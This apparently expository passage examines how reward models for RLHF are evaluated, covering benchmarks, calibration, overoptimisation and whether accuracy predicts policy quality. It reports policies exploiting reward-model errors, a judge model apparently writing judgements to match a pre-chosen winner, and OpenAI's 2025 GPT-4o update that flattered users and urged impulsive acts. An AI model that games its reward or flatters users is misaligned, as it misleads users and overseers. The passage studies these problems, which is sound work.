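The overall accuracy of 63 per cent may be less poor than it sounds, because it includes many pairs that the annotators could hardly tell apart. A score near 50 per cent on those pairs may be about as good as any model can do. It is more worrying that the helpfulness model got almost one in five pairs wrong when one answer was significantly better.

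Overall accuracy depends on the mix of pairs as well as on the model. If the four levels made up 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a test set, from clearest to closest, the helpfulness model would score 70.2 per cent overall. With the proportions reversed, it would score 61.7 per cent. In Meta's own data, the share of close pairs rose over the 14 weekly batches as the chat model improved and both answers were more often good. A reward model's accuracy on the newest data could therefore fall without the model getting worse.

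The mix also makes it harder to compare accuracy between companies. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences, so its test sets have no equivalent of Meta's closest pairs. This may be one reason Meta's helpfulness model was more accurate on Anthropic's data than on Meta's own.

An average can also obscure a trade-off. Meta tried changing the training loss to

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

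where the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. With m = 3 for significantly better answers, a score difference of 3 incurs the same loss that a difference of 0 would without the margin, so training pushes the scores of such pairs further apart. This raised accuracy on significantly better answers from 79.1 to 80.7 per cent and lowered it on the closest pairs from 54.5 to 54.3. The overall accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. A developer who mainly wants to avoid bad mistakes would care more about the gain of 1.6 points on the clearest pairs.

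For the safety model, Meta also divided the pairs by whether each answer was safe. Accuracy was 94.3 per cent when the chosen answer was safe and the rejected one wasn't, but only 56.9 per cent when both were safe and 59.9 per cent when both were unsafe. The model was therefore very good at its main task, picking a safe answer over an unsafe one, but little better than guessing at ranking two safe answers. Its overall accuracy of 64.5 per cent is not a good estimate of its accuracy on any of these groups.

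These figures come from a version trained with an extra loss that teaches the model to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. Adding the loss raised overall accuracy by less than a point, from 63.7 to 64.5 per cent, but it raised the share of unsafe answers scoring below a fixed cut-off from 73.0 to 90.4 per cent. Pairwise accuracy can't measure this kind of improvement, because adding a constant to every score would move answers across the cut-off without changing the order of any pair. The absolute scores mattered to Meta because during reinforcement learning it used the safety score in place of the helpfulness score whenever the safety score fell below a threshold.

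### Accuracy on very good answers

Bai and colleagues' reward models were less accurate at comparing two high-scoring answers, perhaps because such answers have similar scores, are rare in the training data, or are harder to tell apart.

A calibration curve for high-scoring pairs would show whether similar scores explain the whole fall in accuracy. If they don't, adding very good answers to the training data would show whether the fall was due to having too few of them. If the problem is that the pairs are hard to judge, a larger base model might help.

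All three causes limit what a policy can learn once most of its answers are good. Bai and colleagues expected diminishing returns from further training at that point, so they updated the reward model roughly every week with comparisons between the newest policy's answers. Accuracy measured on an old policy's answers may not hold for the new ones, so the test set needs the same updates.

Meta checked its reward scores against ratings of individual answers as well as comparisons. Three annotators rated answers from 1 to 7, and the average reward score rose with the rating for both helpfulness and safety. Meta concluded that the scores are useful for judging single answers, even though it had trained the reward models on pairs. The pairwise loss doesn't guarantee this, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

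Mean scores can rise steadily with ratings even when individual answers are often out of order. Suppose answers rated 5 have a mean score of 0.6, answers rated 4 have a mean of 0.5, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. A randomly chosen answer rated 5 would outscore one rated 4 only 64 per cent of the time. *Llama 2* calls its reward models "well calibrated" because their mean scores rise with the ratings, but this is not calibration in the sense of matching probabilities to frequencies.

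Accuracy also doesn't measure how a model reaches its verdict. Generative reward models write out their reasoning first, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked that reasoning separately. The paper's model compares two answers on several criteria and then names a winner. Further training that rewarded only a correct winner raised its accuracy from 72.8 to 74.9 per cent, but its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was picking a winner and then writing judgements to match. The reference judgements used to score the criteria may contain errors, because a language model organised them from human feedback.

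### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

Developers who test on their own data can't compare their results with anyone else's. *RewardBench* (2024) offered a common test of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The prompts cover ordinary chat, chat where the answers differ subtly, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and programming). By the end of 2024, the best reward models got at least 95 per cent of the comparisons right.

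Accuracy was much lower on people's actual votes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports accuracies of roughly 57 to 66 per cent on subsets of its human preference data. InternLM2-20B-Reward, for example, scored 59 to 63 per cent on these subsets, compared with 90.2 per cent on RewardBench. Label noise can account for part of this gap. RewardBench contains many pairs with a definite right answer, whereas a vote records one person's choice between two answers that may be equally good. Neither score therefore proves that the model succeeds or fails on real conversations.

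*RM-Bench* (2024) addresses a different weakness in tests, where the better answer often looks better too. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer that differ only subtly in content. Both come in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three of them, the same style in three, and the less elaborate style in three.

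A reward model that scored answers only on style would get all of the first group right, half of the second and none of the third. Its average would be 50 per cent, but the three separate figures would reveal its reliance on style. *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best at the time struggled to beat guessing when style favoured the incorrect answer.

Chen and colleagues tested a range of models on both benchmarks in 2026. The table shows the overall accuracy, in per cent, of six of them, including their own model, STEP-GRM. The last three write a judgement before choosing.

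| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 67.3 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 68.3 |
| SteerLM-RM-70B | 88.8 | 52.5 |
| STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B | 87.2 | 75.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 72.5 |
| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B | 82.2 | 74.4 |

The three models that output only a score have the highest accuracy on RewardBench and the lowest on RM-Bench. The contrast is clearest for the Skywork model, which got 96.1 per cent on RewardBench's reasoning questions but 54.7 per cent on mathematics and 53.2 per cent on code in RM-Bench. Chen and colleagues chose these models to compare with their own, and several date from 2024, so the table doesn't show the highest scores reached by 2026.

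*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the original benchmark with harder questions. Many earlier tests had taken their prompts from benchmarks that developers also use to evaluate language models. About 70 per cent of the new prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users, and the team checked for overlap with 20 common benchmarks. In five of the six categories, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy.

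| Category | Prompts | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models independently judge it accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | It matches the majority result, and a person has checked it |
| Safety | 450 | It correctly declines a request, according to a language model with a rubric |
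| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual prompt, not a slightly altered one |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers |

The ties category covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score all seven colours above any wrong answer without strongly preferring one of the seven. Suppose a model gives red 5.0, violet 4.1, the other five colours scores in between, and brown 3.9. Every correct answer scores above brown, which earns the model part of the credit. But violet's lead over brown is only 0.2, while the correct answers differ by as much as 0.9, so the model loses the rest. An ordinary preference pair can't reveal this fault, because one answer always counts as worse.

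Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, but some of that drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that does this for one wrong answer 90 per cent of the time would do it for all three 73 per cent of the time (0.9³) if the comparisons were independent. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because a high score for the right answer helps in all three comparisons. The Skywork model fell from 93.8 per cent on RewardBench to 75.8 per cent on RewardBench 2. Since 0.938³ is 0.83, the format could explain up to 11 of the 18 points.

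Malik and colleagues also see signs that developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark. Scores on the two versions were less closely related for other developers' models than for the ones the team trained itself.

When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best model, a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 77.2 per cent, and the next four scored between 76.1 and 76.7. An average over these categories has a margin of error of roughly ±2 points, so the order of the top five is uncertain without a pair-by-pair comparison. The margins for single categories are wider. The Skywork model scored 40.3 per cent on precise instructions, with a margin of ±7.6 points because the category has 160 prompts, though this is still clearly better than guessing.

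Results by category can still be more useful than the average. In the team's own training runs, one dataset helped most with safety and focus, and another helped most with factuality. Combining them gave the best average on every base model. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters did better at mathematics than some built on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Finding out whether a higher score leads to a better policy requires separate experiments with policies.

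### The same questions, reworded

Relying on any of these figures means assuming that a reward model would still prefer the same answer if the answers were phrased slightly differently. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested this by altering the inputs of RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some changes imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors or paraphrases. Others are deliberately awkward, such as putting ten quotation marks around each text, or adding the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one.

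In the mathematics questions, the chosen answer always puts its result in a box, and the rejected one always puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95 per cent to as low as 73. The reward models had evidently been relying on the format as well as the mathematics. A held-out set does not protect against this kind of shortcut, because every pair has the same difference in format.

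Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on altered versions of a benchmark, and all ten lost accuracy. Some changes pushed models below 50 per cent. Among the seven models that output only a score, the most accurate on the original questions lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. Leading models often differ by a point or two, so small changes can reorder them, and ranking first on the original benchmark is weak evidence that a model is the best.

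The team also trained its own reward model on a public dataset unrelated to the benchmark. The second and third columns show the model's percentage accuracy before and after the changes.

| Category | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 |
| Subtle chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered this model's accuracy by 5.0 points on chat, 6.6 on subtle chat and 11.8 on safety. Since nobody had tuned the model to RewardBench, overfitting to that benchmark can't fully explain these drops. Part of the drop may come from the paraphrases themselves. A language model wrote them, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand, so some may have damaged the better answer or improved the worse one.

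Wu and colleagues then trained a second version with a penalty proportional to the squared difference between its scores for an answer and for a paraphrase of that answer. On the original questions, this version was less accurate in every category, falling from 93.6 to 90.5 per cent on chat, for example. On the altered questions, it was more accurate in three of the four categories, rising from 78.3 to 82.6 per cent on chat, and it improved even under changes unrelated to paraphrasing. Accuracy on safety fell from 75.3 to 73.1 per cent, possibly because the training data contained no safety examples. A developer who looked only at the original benchmark would have rejected the second version, even though it was more accurate on the altered questions in most categories.

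## Experiments that compare these measures with the resulting policy

Developers measure a reward model's accuracy or calibration because they want to know how good the resulting policy will be. To test whether these measures predict policy quality, researchers measure several reward models, use each one to select or train a policy, and calculate the correlation between the measurements and the quality of the policies. A correlation of 1 means that the measure predicts the outcome perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help. Pearson correlation uses the values themselves, while Spearman correlation uses only their order.

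These experiments also need a way to judge the finished policies. Human judges are the most convincing but also the most expensive, so many studies use standard tests or a second reward model instead.

### A reward model in place of human judges

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each of the ten in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations of a copy and a true reward. They measured a copy's accuracy by how often it agreed with the true reward about which of two answers from RewardBench was better.

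For each combination, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 once on the copy and once on the true reward. They then measured the improvement from training on the copy as a share of the improvement from training on the true reward. For example, if training on the true reward raises the policy's average true reward from 1 to 3, and training on the copy raises it from 1 to 2.2, the copy has achieved 60 per cent of the improvement.

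Accuracy had a Spearman correlation with this outcome of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, which seems harsh for 0.75, but the Pearson correlations imply that accuracy accounted for only about 57 per cent of the variation in outcomes with best-of-n and 41 per cent with PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality.

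These correlations may be higher than they would be in real projects. All ten reward models had the same base model, so a copy and its "true" reward probably shared many errors, which comparing the two couldn't reveal. The copies also differed only in their flipped labels, whereas a developer usually chooses between reward models with different base models and training data.

### Which accuracy predicts best

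The correlation also depended on how the team measured accuracy. Using only test answers from the model that would become the policy raised the correlation slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64.

The quality of the answers mattered more. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, while for PPO it was more predictive when the test compared very good answers with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model soon has to judge mostly good answers. Their PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would have strengthened this effect. Bai and colleagues had found that accuracy falls on these high-scoring answers.

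The choice of prompts for measuring accuracy also mattered. With best-of-n, the outcome on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics questions, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy in the other categories. With PPO, the correlation was just 0.15 even for accuracy on mathematics. Training on one kind of prompt may have changed the policy's answers to the others.

Testing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations by only 0.02 to 0.03. When the team also held the number of human comparisons constant, extra answers still helped with best-of-n, though the benefit soon shrank. In that test, extra answers made no significant difference with PPO.

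The ECE was a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, reported that a lower ECE went with better answers. The weak correlation makes sense for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Without a penalty, multiplying all the scores by a constant wouldn't change which policy is best under PPO either, although it would change the ECE. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether calibration matters when training includes the penalty.

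### Why selecting on a score also selects its errors

The answer with the highest score usually has two advantages: it is good, and the reward model has overrated it. This is the regressional Goodhart effect. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, and from regression to the mean. Wen and colleagues write it as

score = true quality + error,

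where the error is independent of the quality.

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any high score is error. The highest-scoring of 16 answers has an expected score of 2.50 but an expected quality of only 1.25. A perfect reward model would pick an answer with an expected quality of 1.77.

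If the size of the errors changes, accuracy and the results of best-of-n change together. Wen and colleagues calculated the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple formula. Let ρ be the correlation between score and quality. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π,

with the arcsine in radians. The average share of a high score that reflects real quality is ρ², and best-of-n achieves a share ρ of the improvement that a perfect reward model would.

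| Pairwise accuracy | Share of a high score that is real | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

If this were all that mattered, a developer could predict the outcome of best-of-n from the accuracy, and quality would never fall as n increased. At 75 per cent accuracy, increasing n from 16 to 100 would raise the expected quality of the selected answer from 1.25 to 1.77, though its score would rise faster.

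Errors that depend on quality can do much more harm. Suppose one answer in 100 is a confident falsehood with a quality of −2, and the reward model always gives it a score of 5. The other answers are as before. These falsehoods appear in only about 2 per cent of pairs, so they lower accuracy from 75 to about 73.5 per cent. But a falsehood is nearly always selected if it is among the candidates, and the chance that at least one is present is 4 per cent with four answers, 15 per cent with 16 and 63 per cent with 100. The expected quality of the selected answer is about 0.62 with four answers and 0.77 with 16, but −0.62 with 100, which is worse than picking an answer at random.

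This is overoptimisation, and Wen and colleagues found it in some of their combinations. When the true reward was the model trained on clean labels, true quality hardly fell however many answers the copies chose from. When the true reward was a model trained with 15 per cent of labels flipped, true quality eventually fell with nearly all the copies as the number of answers grew. The copies' accuracies were similar in both cases, so accuracy did not predict the fall.

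### Votes on nine trained policies

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* used human judges and tested which of 12 measures on its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, best predicted the quality of a trained policy. The benchmark includes 16,038 votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users, who compared the answers of 20 leading language models. It also includes questions with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems.

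Nine policies were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different popular reward model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the chosen answer in each preference pair over the rejected one. The original Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer was used as the chosen answer and one of the others as the rejected answer. The training of the nine policies therefore differed only in which answers the reward models had picked.

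The team then put the policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes. The best policy was rated 1216 and the worst 1172. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 44 points means winning about 56 per cent of comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was rated 1178 before this training, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, despite its high score on RewardBench. Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies.

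Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor. The benchmark's overall Pearson correlation with the final ratings was 0.77, and the correlation for accuracy reached 0.80 when the team gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, such as difficult prompts or mathematics. The team suggests that a good average is not enough because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training.

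By contrast, how well a reward model ranked the 20 language models overall had almost no correlation with the final ratings. This is plausible because DPO depends on the individual choices, and a reward model can score many answers wrongly but still rank the language models correctly once the mistakes average out. The team's Brier score also compares language models rather than single answers, so its result is weak evidence about the calibration of individual predictions.

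The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.22 to 0.95. Choosing the best of many measures also exaggerates how well that measure performs. The accuracy labels and the final ratings came from users of the same website, so a shared taste for certain formatting could have raised the correlation, which fell slightly when the team adjusted the ratings for style. Finally, every answer used in training came from the starting policy, so the policy had less opportunity to find and exploit the reward model's errors than it would have had with PPO.

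### RewardBench 2 and the policy's lineage

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on both uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, each of 113 reward models selected from 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The selected answers were scored on seven standard tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and following instructions. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on these tests was 0.87, and the benchmark's factuality questions were the most predictive.

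The team deliberately used a fairly weak language model. Stronger ones answered so many questions correctly on every attempt that the choice of reward model made less difference. The correlation of 0.87 may therefore be lower for stronger policies.

The results with PPO were different. The team trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. The model scored 54.1 before training. The table shows the range of scores for each group of reward models. The last two columns use different tests, so their scores cannot be compared.

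| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Tulu 3, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Based on Tulu 3, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

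The three models based on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting answers. But the highest-scoring model, at 72.9, raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5, while a Tulu-based reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised it to 60.2.

Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in lineage. The policy and the reward model came from different lines of training, and sharing a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, was not enough to prevent the gap. The gap remained when the team reduced the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

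They don't establish why the mismatch is so harmful. The Llama-based models were good at judging the starting policy's answers, so the harm probably began as training changed those answers. The practical advice is to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from the policy's own lineage, rather than to download the finished reward model. They also cite Razin and colleagues, who found that the spread of a reward model's scores across a policy's answers also affects training.

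### Why the correlations vary so much

The correlation in the 17 PPO results also depends heavily on which reward models are included. The Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and results after PPO, calculated from the team's published scores, is 0.72 for all 17 models. It rises to 0.88 without the five mismatched models and falls to −0.26 when the three deliberately poor models are also excluded. With only nine models left, that last value is indistinguishable from zero.

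The benchmark can therefore identify a terrible reward model, but it couldn't rank the nine decent ones, whose policies finished within 1.2 points of each other. Developers usually have to choose between decent reward models, so a high correlation that comes mostly from a few terrible ones doesn't help them much.

A narrow range of accuracies may also explain a low correlation in *R-Align* (2026), a study of reward models that write out their reasons. On one benchmark, the models' accuracies ranged from 73 to 76 per cent, and their correlation with the quality of the trained policies was only 0.37. The correlation was 0.95 for a score that took account of the written reasons. A model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason may misjudge answers once the policy starts writing different ones.

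How closely the test matches the intended use also matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same Tulu model on multilingual prompts with each of 17 reward models, using a method related to PPO. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the study's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60 per cent.

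Teams often find that their own benchmark predicts outcomes best, partly because they often choose the final tests too. Even then, the prediction can be poor. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, correlated more strongly with outcomes than two rival benchmarks, but its Spearman correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. These values are consistent with a comparison of six reward models, and with so few, chance could easily account for them.

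### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared reward models trained on human preferences with ones trained on a large language model's preferences, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). For each of three tasks, they trained one reward model of each kind, then used each to train a policy with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO.

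For summaries and helpful dialogue, the table shows the percentage of comparisons in which human evaluators preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's. For harmless dialogue, it shows the percentage of answers they rated harmless, which was 64 per cent for the starting policy.

| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | Policy result, human labels | Policy result, AI labels |
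|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3 | 74.2 | 73 | 71 |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0 | 67.8 | 64 | 63 |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1 | 69.7 | 76 | 88 |

The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate on all three tasks, by as much as eight points. Yet the policies trained with them were about as good on two tasks and clearly better on the third. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries 50 per cent of the time and its helpful answers 52 per cent of the time.

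The accuracy test favoured the reward models trained on human labels, because its labels came from the same human datasets. Part of their lead may have come from learning those annotators' habits, which wouldn't necessarily make a policy's answers better for other people. How the team chose the final policies may also have narrowed the gap. They saved several versions during training and picked one by using a language model judge and reading about a dozen examples, which would tend to reject versions that had exploited the reward model.

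In another comparison on summaries, the less accurate of two reward models produced the better policy. It had an accuracy of 74.2 per cent and was trained on AI labels from a prompt with detailed instructions and a request for reasoning. The other, trained on AI labels from a simple prompt, had an accuracy of 77.9 per cent. Two reward models are too few to calculate a correlation, but the result shows that a lead of almost four points in accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy.

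### How training moves the policy away from the test set

As training changes the policy, the reward model scores answers that are less and less like those in the held-out set. Bai and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 by splitting their preference data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy with one reward model and used the other only to score the policy's answers.

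The scores from both reward models rose at first. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the score from the model used in training became higher than the other. Such a gap shows that part of the improvement came from exploiting errors specific to that model.

The second reward model can't detect errors that both models share. Suppose each model's score is the sum of true quality, an error common to both models and an error specific to that model, and that all three vary by the same amount. If training raises the first model's score by 3 points purely by selecting on that score, each part should rise by 1 point on average. The second model's score should then rise by 2 points, although true quality rises by only 1. The first model overstates the improvement by 2 points, but the two scores differ by only 1.

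Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, argue that the two-halves test may have understated the problem in this way, because both reward models started from base models trained on the same text. To find out how much the starting point matters, they trained five base models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. For each of three tasks, they then trained five reward models from each base model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

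The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on helpful dialogue averaged 69.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models with different base models each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. This was true at every size, for both dialogue and summaries.

Different choices would be harmless if the top few answers were equally good. It is more worrying that reward models with other base models gave the selected answers much lower scores than the model that had selected them. Reward models with the same base model as the selecting model scored these answers higher than those with other base models did, which suggests that they shared some of its errors. Using larger models didn't eliminate the gap.

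Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies to write summaries, and at regular intervals had pairs of reward models rank five summaries of the same post. The rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was small. Agreement was also lower between reward models with different base models than between those with the same one. The held-out accuracy of 69 per cent therefore applied to all 25 reward models at the start, but could no longer be relied on for any of them once the policy had changed.

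Combining five reward models gave better results than using one, especially when the five had different base models. If only one of them overrates a bad answer, taking the median of the five scores discards the inflated score. But the median can't correct a mistake that all five make. Even with combined scores, policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained on people's preferences between summaries wrote ones that were too long. Assistants also overused formulaic answers.

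### An update that passed its tests

Testing the finished policy can also fail, as it did with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the tests had indicated before the release:

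- Offline tests, which measure abilities such as mathematics and programming as well as chat and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared the results, the users seemed to like it. These tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
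- Some expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI released the update because of favourable results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. People who had read the model's responses and talked to it had noticed a problem that the numbers did not show, but their objection was too vague to explain what was wrong.

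These tests examined the trained model, so they are only indirect evidence about the reward signal. OpenAI published no accuracy or calibration figures for its reward models. Its early assessment was that several changes combined to cause the problem, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

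If that is right, the A/B tests were a poor check on this reward because they relied partly on the same kind of ratings. A flattering answer could do well in both training and testing. A second reward model with the same errors as the first would be a poor check for the same reason. Expert testers didn't depend on those ratings, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release based on qualitative evidence like theirs, even when A/B tests look good.
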